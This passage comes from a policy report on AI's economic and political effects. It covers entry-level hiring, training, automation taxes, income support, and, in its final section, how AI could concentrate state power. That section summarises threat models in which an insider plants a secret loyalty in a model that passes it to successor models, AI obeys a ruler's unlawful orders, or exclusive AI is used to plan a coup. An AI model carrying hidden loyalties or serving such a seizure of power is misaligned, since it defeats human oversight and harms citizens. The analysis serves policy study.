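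The wage models also give reason for caution, because in them pay can rise before it falls. In the table with three machines per worker, pay more than doubles by the time machines can do half of all tasks, then loses all of that gain by the time they can do three-quarters. Several more years of rising wages would therefore fit the optimistic scenario and the pessimistic ones equally well.

Current data suggest that employers stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, that young people are affected first, and that experience has protected workers so far. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. An 11% fall in the more exposed occupations over three and a half years is much slower than that, though the prediction runs until 2030. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

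### Who trains the next seniors

The Stanford results suggest that a future shortage of senior workers is a real danger, because employers are adding experienced people whose knowledge comes from practice while cutting the entry-level jobs that provide it. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post he worried about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers".

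The shortage would be hard to see while it was forming. A profession of 30,000 people with 30-year careers needs 1,000 recruits a year. If recruitment halves for six years, the profession ends up 3,000 people short, which is only 10% of the total, and AI may more than make up for the lost output. But ten years after the cuts began, the profession has only half the usual number of people with four to ten years' experience, the group that would normally be taking over from the seniors. Doubling recruitment would restore the headcount in three years, but the new recruits would still lack that experience.

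Each firm has a good reason to leave training to its competitors. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year and used to do routine work worth $70,000 a year, so training her for three years cost the firm $30,000. If she was then worth $40,000 a year more than her salary, the firm got its money back in nine months. Now suppose software does the same routine work for $10,000 a year. Her work is worth no more than that to the firm, so training her costs $210,000, which takes more than five years to recover. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer her a higher salary long before then.

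Employers could respond by changing what juniors do. A law firm might have its trainees sit in on negotiations or check the software's drafts against the client's documents, and treat the cost as an investment. But nobody yet knows whether checking drafts teaches as much as writing them. AI might also shorten training, because trainees could practise on simulated clients all day and some jobs may need less expertise.

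Governments can share the cost of training. Britain announced an apprenticeship levy in 2015 and began collecting it in 2017 from employers with annual pay bills above £3 million. Firms get the money back by training apprentices, so those that train none still help pay for training. Such schemes also subsidise training that would have happened regardless, and if human-level AI arrives soon, some of the money will go on skills that will soon lose their market value.

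An employer can hedge by hiring more trainees than the current value of their work would justify. A firm that usually takes 20 trainees and now takes eight still has supervisors who know how to teach, and it can expand again if AI stalls. A firm that takes none for six years would have to rebuild its whole training system, probably while its competitors are trying to do the same.

### Would cheaper legal work mean more lawyers?

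Recruitment needn't fall if cheaper work brings in enough new customers, as Chang (2026) predicts for lawyers in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because industries that couldn't previously afford steam power began to use it.

Chang expects AI to expand legal work in a similar way. Lower costs would bring in people who can't afford a lawyer today. Low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Clients and courts would also expect more thorough work once it was cheap, and lawyers would have new tasks, such as checking what AI produced. If complying with rules became cheaper, legislators might write more of them.

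The argument depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If AI halves the hours a lawyer spends on each case, the number of cases has to more than double before lawyers' total hours increase. Chang's own evidence from energy suggests that such a strong response is unusual. Studies typically find that extra use cancels 20% to 40% of an efficiency saving, and for oil, price effects across the economy cancel another 20% to 30%. Even added together, these effects fall well short of the 100% needed before total use starts to rise. Roads come closer, since traffic on American urban motorways grows about as fast as their capacity.

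Chang also cites bank tellers. After cash machines spread, the number of tellers in a typical branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, but total teller employment grew because banks opened so many branches. The number of urban branches rose by 43%, which still implies about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, so the growth must have come from other places or other years. Teller jobs have since declined as customers moved to online banking, which shows that even if one technology creates work for 20 years, a later one can remove it.

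Evidence from American courts partly supports Chang. Cases with lawyers on both sides now produce longer records, which fits the prediction that standards will rise. But the surge in people suing without a lawyer suggests that many people with unmet legal needs are bypassing the profession. A tenant with a $1,000 deposit at stake won't pay a lawyer $3,000, or even $1,500 if AI lowers the fee, but she may well use a free chatbot.

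The case for more lawyers would be much weaker with human-level AI, since AI could also do the additional work. New kinds of job might not preserve demand for human work either. About 60% of Americans work in kinds of job that didn't exist in 1940, but Korinek and Suh point out that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI model, for instance, involves deciding what to ask for, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do each of those tasks could do the new job as soon as the job existed. Demand for human lawyers would then depend largely on what work the law reserves for them and on how many clients insist on a person.

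### Dismissals and the people nobody hires

California's September 2026 law requires a person to corroborate dismissals based mainly on software. This should help someone whom a program has wrongly marked as unproductive, provided the manager has the time and authority to disagree with the result.

It doesn't stop an employer from replacing staff with AI, as long as a person makes that decision. It also doesn't help young people whom firms never hire, and the Stanford data show most of the adjustment happening there. Stronger protection could make their position worse, because if dismissing staff becomes slow and expensive, an employer who suspects that AI will do a job in three years has another reason not to fill it now.

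Requiring notice of layoffs avoids some of this problem. American federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. A legislature could lengthen that period when software is replacing the workers, which would give them more time to look for another job and give officials early figures on how many are being displaced. A longer period for all mass layoffs would be easier to enforce, because employers could evade an AI-only rule by giving another reason for the layoffs. Legislators can write such rules in a year or so, and they lose little by first waiting to see whether layoffs increase.

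### Schools and licensing bodies

Medical and law schools can't wait in the same way. An American who starts university in autumn 2027 can become a lawyer in 2034 at the earliest. To become a doctor, she needs four years of university, four of medical school and three to seven of supervised training as a resident, so she would finish between 2038 and 2042. Her teachers have to choose a curriculum without knowing whether human-level AI will arrive before she qualifies.

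Cutting medical training places now would be the riskiest response. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many can't find enough of them. If medical schools had taken his advice, the shortage would be much worse and would last into the 2030s. Training too many doctors is also expensive, but surplus doctors can treat patients until it becomes clear whether they are needed.

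Schools could instead make long courses easier to leave. Law schools might award a useful qualification after the first year, such as one that lets students help tenants and benefit claimants under supervision. A student would then lose less if the market for lawyers collapsed while she was studying. Medical schools could teach practice with patients earlier and more of the textbook material later, since AI is already strongest at textbook knowledge.

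Licensing bodies have to decide what their exams should test. An exam that mostly rewards remembering rules tests knowledge that anyone can get from AI. Candidates could take one part without AI, to show that they can notice its mistakes, and another part with it. Such changes take years. The organisation that writes most of the American bar exam approved a redesign in January 2021 and scheduled the first sitting for July 2026.

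A licensing body could also let people with less training do more. If nurses using AI diagnosed common illnesses as safely as doctors, a state could license them to do it, and patients would get cheaper care. Doctors would have an interest in opposing this, so a regulator should collect evidence from trials and not rely on the profession's opinion alone.

Medicine also shows how to keep training places open when juniors don't pay for themselves. The American government subsidises hospitals for training residents, mainly through Medicare, its health insurance for older people. Governments could subsidise training in law or accountancy in a similar way. But a government that pays for places also controls how many there are. In 1997 Congress capped the number of places Medicare would fund, and it didn't add a substantial number until December 2020, when it approved 1,000.

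The lead times below are rough estimates based on these cases.

| Choice | Lead time | If AI matches experienced professionals by 2036 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms keep recruiting some juniors | Five to ten years to produce a senior | They have paid to train people whose skills lose value | They have seniors whom their competitors must bid for |
| A training levy or subsidy | About two years, then the training itself | Some public money is wasted | Some money goes to firms that would have trained people anyway |
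| New licensing exams | About five years | The exams need changing again | Professionals are better at catching AI's mistakes |
| Fewer places at medical and law schools | Seven to 15 years to reverse | Fewer people have wasted their studies | Patients and clients face a long shortage |
| Longer notice of mass layoffs | About a year | Workers have more time to prepare, though perhaps nowhere to go | Employers bear a modest cost |

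## Taxes, unemployment insurance and pensions that depend on wages

When software replaces a worker, the treasury loses the tax and contributions on her pay and may have to start paying her a benefit. A government can recover some of the money by taxing whoever gains from the software, and it can wait to set most tax rates and benefit amounts until it knows how far wages will fall. But it needs payment records, legal powers and data to apply them, and these take much longer to create.

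### How much depends on wages

The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. About a third came from payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, and about half came from individual income tax. Corporate income tax supplied less than a tenth. Individual income tax also covers dividends and business profits, but if two-thirds of it comes from wages, then taxes on wages, including payroll taxes, supply roughly two-thirds of all federal revenue.

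Britain's tax revenue depends less on wages because the country also has a large value added tax (VAT) on most of what people buy. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm* puts income tax and national insurance, the British payroll tax, at almost half of tax receipts, and corporation tax at about 11%.

Public pensions in both countries rely mainly on contributions from people now in work. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain that in the United States a new retiree's Social Security benefit is also tied to average wages, while later increases only match prices. If wages stagnated while profits soared, new pensions would stagnate too, which would limit the damage to the budget at retirees' expense.

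American unemployment insurance depends more on the number of jobs than on how well they pay. Employers owe federal unemployment tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. Cutting an accountant's pay therefore costs the system little, while dismissing her ends the tax on her wages and adds a claim. States charge an employer more after it dismisses people, but not when it stops recruiting graduates.

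### What a falling labour share does to revenue

Suppose wages are 55% of national income and the government taxes them at 30%, while the other 45% goes to owners of capital, who pay 15%. Revenue is then 16.5% plus 6.75%, or 23.25% of national income. If wages fall to 30% of national income, revenue is 9% plus 10.5%, or 19.5%. National income would then have to grow by about 19% to raise as much revenue as before.

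With w as the labour share, revenue as a share of income is

R = 0.30w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.15 + 0.15w.

Each ten-point fall in the labour share therefore costs the government 1.5% of national income. The government could also make up the loss without any growth by raising the tax on capital from 15% to a little over 20%, assuming owners of capital don't respond by investing less or moving their profits abroad.

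AI could take a long time to make the economy 19% larger. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in American business, the economy would be about 5% larger than otherwise after ten years and 16% larger after thirty. Ordinary growth would add far more over thirty years, but the government would need most of the resulting revenue for pensions, salaries and health care, which would also become more expensive.

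In this scenario workers and owners share the gains in proportion to their present incomes, and after thirty years federal debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175% that official projections imply. Only two of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while thirty come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, so Congress would have to let retirees and public services fall behind the rest of the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would, because for decades it has kept most kinds of spending outside the big benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP. In their harshest scenario, 6% fewer people work and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they recommend policies that would work in several of them.

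### Taxing profits, spending and capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate the normal return on an investment, the least that investors would accept, from rent, which is anything above it. For example, investors might want at least $8 million a year to build a data centre. If it earns $20 million a year, the other $12 million is rent. A government could take half the rent and the investors would still build, because they would keep $14 million. If the government took half of all profits instead, they would not build a data centre expected to earn $10 million, because they would keep only $5 million.

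It is hard to distinguish profits that reward a company for taking risks from profits beyond that. A company that lost money for years before its model succeeded will say that all its profits are a reward for the risk. Korinek and Lockwood think that separating the two kinds of profit becomes more worthwhile as the tax base from wages shrinks.

Companies can't escape a consumption tax such as VAT by moving, because it depends on where their customers live. It also reaches shareholders when they spend their profits. But it takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend nearly everything they receive, so a government would have to return some of the money to them.

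Even a consumption tax might eventually fail. If AI systems used most of what they produced to build more AI systems, people would consume only a small part of output. The government would then have to tax the AI capital itself, and decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. Finance ministries don't need to set that tax rate soon, but in a simple version of this problem, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4% a year.

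Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect income to flow increasingly to owners of computers and robots. Ownership is far more concentrated than earnings. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), American incomes score 0.42 before redistribution, wealth 0.75 and holdings of listed shares more than 0.9. They conclude that lasting reductions in inequality require either giving people capital or taxing capital to pay them an income.

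### The argument for taxing automation

Most economists would tax the profits from automation rather than the decision to automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing firms will automate too much, and that only a tax on automation itself can fully correct this.

Under their illustrative figures, a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her $100 in wages from a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 short. She would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated the task loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

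Each further task costs more to connect to AI. The firm will automate any task that costs less than $66.50 to connect, though the ten firms together would be better off stopping at $35. Each firm does this even if it foresees the result, because its best choice is the same whether or not its rivals hold back. An automation tax of $31.50 per task would make each firm bear the whole loss its automation causes. A tax on profits wouldn't change the firm's choice, since the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. A universal basic income wouldn't change it either, because the income arrives whether or not the firm automates.

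The same formula suggests that payments linked to lost earnings would do more than a basic income. If benefits replaced 65% of the worker's wages instead of 30%, the lost sales that justify the tax would fall by half, from $35 to $17.50. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly argue that retraining reduces the problem but does not end it.

Their argument also assumes that nothing replaces displaced workers' spending. In the basic model, owners buy none of the industry's products. If they spend some of their profits on those products, the problem remains but may be small. Nobody has measured it for AI. Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* discusses why a collapse in demand is unlikely. Profits are spent on something, and a company that builds a data centre has to hire electricians.

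Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay. Under that assumption, taxing AI production only reduces output, and the government does better to tax the workers whose pay AI raises, such as machine learning engineers, and compensate those whose pay it cuts. Evidence that layoffs were reducing sales across whole industries would favour the automation tax, but so far there is little sign of mass layoffs.

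### What exactly would the tax count?

A tax office can't easily count automated tasks. A new accounting firm that uses AI from its first day never replaces anyone, so a tax on replacing workers would fall only on its older competitors. Several American proposals would therefore tax the use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, favour a surcharge at the point of sale, based on how much the customer uses a model. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

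*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists proposals for taxing AI from several public figures. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo a 10% surcharge on token purchases, and Amodei a 3% levy on revenue from model use. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing the energy that data centres consume.

A fixed charge per token would be a poor tax. One critic estimates that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a price of $10 per million tokens would fall to five cents in a year, and a $1 tax would rise from 10% of the price to twenty times the price. AI companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Weinberg's and Amodei's percentage taxes avoid both problems. However, a company that runs a free model on its own computers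 would not pay them, and they might push customers towards foreign suppliers.

### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

Britain has a different problem from the United States, because much of the profit from AI used in Britain goes to American companies. Suppose a British insurer replaces staff who cost £20 million a year with a model it licenses from an American company for £10 million. At the average rate for rich countries, taxes take about a third of labour costs, or £6.7 million. The insurer's profits rise by £10 million, and it owes 25% of that, or £2.5 million, in corporation tax. The licence fee leaves the country, and the treasury loses about £4.2 million a year.

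In Wossnig's simulation, corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss the fee that the insurer pays the American company. A levy on AI sales to British customers would reach it, as would a tax that the insurer withholds from the payment. The simulation holds AI profits of this kind at about an eighth of output, and Wossnig thinks they could well reach a quarter. Those figures come from one author's model and depend heavily on its assumptions, but the basic problem of taxing fees paid abroad does not.

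To introduce the withholding tax, Britain would have to renegotiate or override its treaty with the United States, which generally prevents either country from taxing royalties paid to residents of the other. A levy on sales is easier to pass, and Britain already has a 2% digital services tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces. But the Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries with such taxes.

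### Ways to pay people

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing income after human-level AI, and they treat how a state distributes money separately from how it raises it. The simplest way to distribute it is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whatever they earn. A payment of $12,000 a year to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or more than 60% of federal revenue in 2025.

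A negative income tax pays people more the less they earn. With a guaranteed $12,000 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings E, the annual payment is

P = 12,000 − 0.5E,

until it reaches zero at $24,000. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, and someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000. A basic income of $12,000 with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave both of them with exactly the same amount. The negative income tax moves much less money through the government's accounts, but it has to know what people are earning now.

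Google DeepMind has published two assessments of such policies, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. The first, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for the company's institute, evaluates eleven policies on whether they give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, last across different scenarios and are feasible. The second, a research paper, uses an automated method with several software agents to assess 24 policies in situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends introducing policies in phases, starting with a negative income tax and adding targeted industrial policy, as the strategy a government would regret least.

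Automated scoring is weak evidence for choosing a negative income tax, since nobody has tried any of these policies in an economy with human-level AI, but there is also a good argument for it. If AI changes little, few extra people qualify and the cost stays low. If wages collapse, payments rise without a new law, and officials never have to decide whether AI or something else caused a person to lose their job. The usual objection, that people who lose 50 cents of each extra dollar they earn will work less, also matters less when there is less work to do. A negative income tax doesn't solve the revenue problem, however. If half the population had no earnings, the government would be paying for something close to a basic income.

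A public wealth fund would buy shares and pay the returns to citizens. This would hedge against falling wages, because the shares should do best when wages do worst. A dividend of $1,000 a year for 270 million adults would need $6.75 trillion invested at 4% after inflation, and a fund that received $100 billion a year would take about 33 years to reach that size. The government would also own part of the companies it regulates, which might make it reluctant to restrain them. Universal basic capital would avoid this conflict by giving the assets to individuals, though people in debt might sell them at once unless the law prevented it. Growiec and colleagues favour it along with a basic income paid from capital taxes.

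| Instrument | Works best if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | Nobody knows how many people will lose pay | Needs up-to-date earnings records |
| Universal basic income | Most people have little or no pay | Very high gross cost |
| Public wealth fund | Share values rise as wages fall | Takes decades to build from ordinary revenue |
| Tax on rents | A few companies earn exceptional profits | Officials must tell rent from a normal return |
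| Consumption tax | Owners spend their profits at home | Hits poor households hardest unless they are compensated |
| Automation tax | Layoffs reduce sales across whole industries | Hard to define, and may slow useful automation |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI suggested shifting taxation from payrolls towards corporate profits and the capital gains of the richest people, and considering a tax on automated labour, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It also suggested a public wealth fund, a safety net that can respond quickly, and benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also suggested trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

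In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Nicastro (2026) praises the portable benefits OpenAI proposes but objects that the company doesn't specify who would pay for the fund. He also cites studies linking higher corporate taxes to lower research spending, and doubts that governments with underfunded pension plans should manage more money.

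Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work*, published in June 2026, links each response to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would pay for retraining, reward employers who keep their staff, and offer wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help people with basic needs. If unemployment reached an unprecedented level, it would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income or a wealth fund.

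US unemployment was 4.3% when the framework appeared (Fortune, 2026), so an ordinary recession could easily push it past 5%. It reached 10% in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. The summary published with Amodei's essay acknowledges that the unemployment rate can fail to show falling pay, and recommends that governments also track wages and the labour share. It includes an offer to help fund the responses and a commitment of $350 million to research and fellowships.

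Both companies have an interest in these plans and, according to Fortune, were preparing to sell shares to the public. A promise of compensation may make voters more willing to accept rapid automation. A wealth fund that buys AI shares would support their price, as would Anthropic's proposal to let certain public investment accounts, now limited to index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. But both companies would also have to pay the taxes they suggest on AI profits. Neither gives a rate for those taxes in its summary, so it is hard to estimate how much they would pay.

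Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, written for the Brookings Institution, examines the costs of one policy, transition insurance, in more detail. The new Congress could pass a new federal tax with a simple majority in the Senate through budget reconciliation, but President Trump could still veto it.

### What a government has to build first

The pandemic tested the United States' payment systems. Congress passed a relief law in late March 2020, and within about three weeks the tax authority had paid tens of millions of people whose bank details it already held. People who didn't file tax returns often waited much longer. Congress also wanted to replace lost wages, but many states' unemployment computers couldn't calculate a different supplement for each person. So it added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and most recipients got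 more than they had earned in their jobs.

These systems would have to do more to run a negative income tax. Americans generally report their income once a year, so someone who lost her job in February might wait until the following spring for a payment based on her tax return. British employers report pay to the tax authority every time they pay somebody, and the main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, uses those reports to adjust payments each month. It works much like a negative income tax for people who qualify. The government announced it in 2010, planned to finish moving people onto it in 2017, and was still moving them at the start of 2026.

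The right tax rates depend on facts and aims that nobody can settle yet. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a government that only wants to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living should first raise taxes on the workers who gain from AI, then lower them. Suppose there are equal numbers of clerks and engineers. If clerks' pay falls from $50,000 to $25,000 while engineers' pay rises to $200,000, a 12.5% tax on engineers' pay covers the clerks' loss. If clerks later earn $15,000 and engineers $700,000, a 5% tax is enough. A government that wants everyone to gain equally has to keep raising the rate. A tax on AI companies' profits may bring in too little at first, even if it could later pay for all the compensation.

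The lead times below are rough estimates, apart from the dated examples.

| Policy | Build early | Can wait | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | Monthly earnings records; bank details for people who file no return; legal authority to pay | The guaranteed amount and how fast it falls | Five to 15 years |
| Larger unemployment benefits | Computers that can calculate each person's benefit | Amount and duration | Three to five years |
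| Public wealth fund | An independent manager, and the first contributions | The dividend | Decades, unless companies hand over shares |
| National consumption tax | Registration of sellers | The rate | About two years; Australia announced its tax in August 1998 and began collecting it in July 2000 |
| Tax on AI licence fees | Treaty changes; a definition of the fee | The rate | Several years |
| Automation tax | Data on which firms replace workers and what happens to their sales | Whether to have one | Unknown until someone finds a workable measure |

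Pensions are also slow to change because people plan their savings over decades, so governments usually phase in changes to what they can expect. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, and the last step takes effect for people who turn 67 in 2027. The source of funding can change faster, since a legislature can decide within months to pay pensions from general taxes, as some countries partly do already.

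## Governments that need fewer people to run them

A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens can earn a wage. If it also gives AI the work of clerks, investigators and soldiers, fewer people are in a position to refuse its orders. Dictators and elected leaders have always needed other people's money and cooperation, which limits what they can do. No government has yet been free of that need, so predictions about what would follow rest on theory and on the history of oil states.

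### How needing people restrains a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes the control people exercise deliberately, for example by voting, from the influence they have because the state can't work without them. States built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers to tax and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments educated their citizens to strengthen the economy, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

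Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and other security forces. If it recruits them from a population it treats too cruelly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order.

An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to comply. Suppose the order needs the help of 50 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently and the ruler can't replace them, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI that always obeys does the work of 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real officials protect the public less than this, because they influence one another and a ruler can work down the ranks until somebody complies, as Nixon did.

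A thousand copies of one AI model act more like one official than like a thousand, because they share the same training. If the model will carry out an unlawful order, no copy will stop it. If its developer has reliably trained it to refuse, every copy will refuse, which nobody could expect of a thousand people.

Human officials are not always a good check on government power. They have carried out massacres and obstructed lawful policies that voters chose. They can also be less fair than good software. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) points out that the US tax authority's current software audits people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. More capable AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

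### Four accounts of what could go wrong

Bullock and his co-authors borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Freedom survives where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could upset this balance in either direction.

AI could make a state too powerful by lowering the cost of watching people. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to overlook small breaches. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers regularly do. A government that used AI to monitor every street camera could hold every driver to the same standard. A single central system might also replace thousands of officials who now use their own judgement, and whoever controlled it would control all the decisions those officials used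 to make.

A state could also become too weak. Citizens and companies might use AI to hide money behind complicated structures, invent identities or organise insurgencies faster than officials could respond. Governments may be slow to use even good tools. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fake firms and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the tax department still failed to follow up consistently.

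Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their governments without anyone planning it. Each agency automates because AI is cheaper and more predictable than staff, and because rival states are doing the same. At first the results look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. But politicians start asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections continue but decide less, and eventually even the leaders may have little control. Kulveit and his co-authors say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

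*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a gap, because job losses or public anger could halt the building of data centres while people still had the power to bargain. But this possibility offers little protection if the automation happens quietly and voters like the results.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, where MacAskill and Moorhouse also work. The paper considers three ways people could deliberately seize power using AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys that leader personally. Somebody inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might then pass on to later models it helped to build. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup or break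 into military computers. None of these routes requires many human accomplices, and the need for accomplices has been the main obstacle to earlier plots.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in people largely because people bring in taxes and profits. If AI brings in the money instead, the owners of AI and the governments that tax it will have less reason to pay for schools, or to keep anyone but themselves comfortable. On this account, that could happen without anyone plotting it or losing control of AI.

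| Account | Who ends up with power | What brings it about | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | An overpowerful state, or nobody able to govern | AI strengthens the state and society unequally | Officials punish every minor offence, or can't enforce serious laws |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Perhaps no human being | Many separate decisions to automate | Officials can no longer explain or overrule AI advice |
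| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | A small group | A deliberate seizure | One leader or company controls the best AI |
| Drago and Laine | Owners of AI and the governments that tax it | People stop being worth investing in | AI income replaces taxes on people while school budgets shrink |

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licensing only a few AI companies also applies inside government, because a president could more easily monopolise AI if only a few secure agencies had it.

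### How far the oil comparison goes

A state that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated, while a state funded by oil needs little more than a port, a pipeline and guards to collect its revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country, whereas oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. With the tax rates used earlier, 30% on wages and 15% on income from capital, the labour share would have to fall from 55% to about 14% before capital supplied as much of a government's revenue as oil does in Saudi Arabia. That fall could take a long time even if human-level AI arrived soon.

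Governments that live on oil differ in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while infant deaths per thousand births fell from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt share more of the money. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government whose AI could detect one before it began.

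Norway did better than either. It put its oil revenue into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remained a democracy. But it had stable elections, honest courts and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already fairly democratic. A model described by Princeton University has a similar result for economies. In it, regions with more human and social capital before extraction starts are much more likely to escape the resource curse, though a shock such as a fall in prices can push even a diversified region into dependence. A reader's comment on *The Intelligence Curse* rightly objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to show that institutions caused their different outcomes.

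Larger studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Comparing a country with its own past matters because it may have been undemocratic before it had oil, as Saudi Arabia was. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had been keeping.

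If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on the state getting the revenue from AI. The United States might collect a great deal from AI companies, but Britain, which buys most of its AI abroad, could end up closer to the state that can't govern than to an oil kingdom.

On income alone, then, established democracies have reason for some confidence. But studies of oil states can't test the strongest part of the argument, because every oil state still needed people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks. Norway also still taxes wages. And oil runs out, which has given Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas income from AI might not run out.

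### Voters, courts and rival powers

Rulers would still face voters, judges, foreign governments and rival companies. Voters could demand a share of AI profits, as Norwegians did with oil, and a court could strike down an unlawful use of AI. These checks already work in rich democracies, so critics can reasonably ask why employing fewer clerks would make them fail.

Legislatures and courts can check a leader's power, but they depend partly on how people respond to the leader's orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in and voted the decree down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. It credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If machines had carried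 out those orders promptly, they might have kept the lawmakers out.

Foreign rivals are an even less certain check. They may deter a ruler from attacking them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the same rivalry to push governments to automate their armies and offices quickly. Rival AI companies could help more, since any one developer would find it harder to betray a government that buys from several.

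The objection is strongest for the next few years, while people still fill nearly all the important posts. Voters and legislators therefore have their best chance to set limits now, before governments automate those posts.

### What governments use in late 2026

Most known government AI helps officials without replacing them. Inventories of AI in US federal agencies listed over 1,000 uses in 2023, such as predicting crop yields and sorting documents, and more than 1,700 in 2024. Bullock and colleagues found that most of the 2023 uses processed data or advised a person, and that none was an agent doing varied, complex work by itself. The inventories are too old to show what agencies do with newer AI agents.

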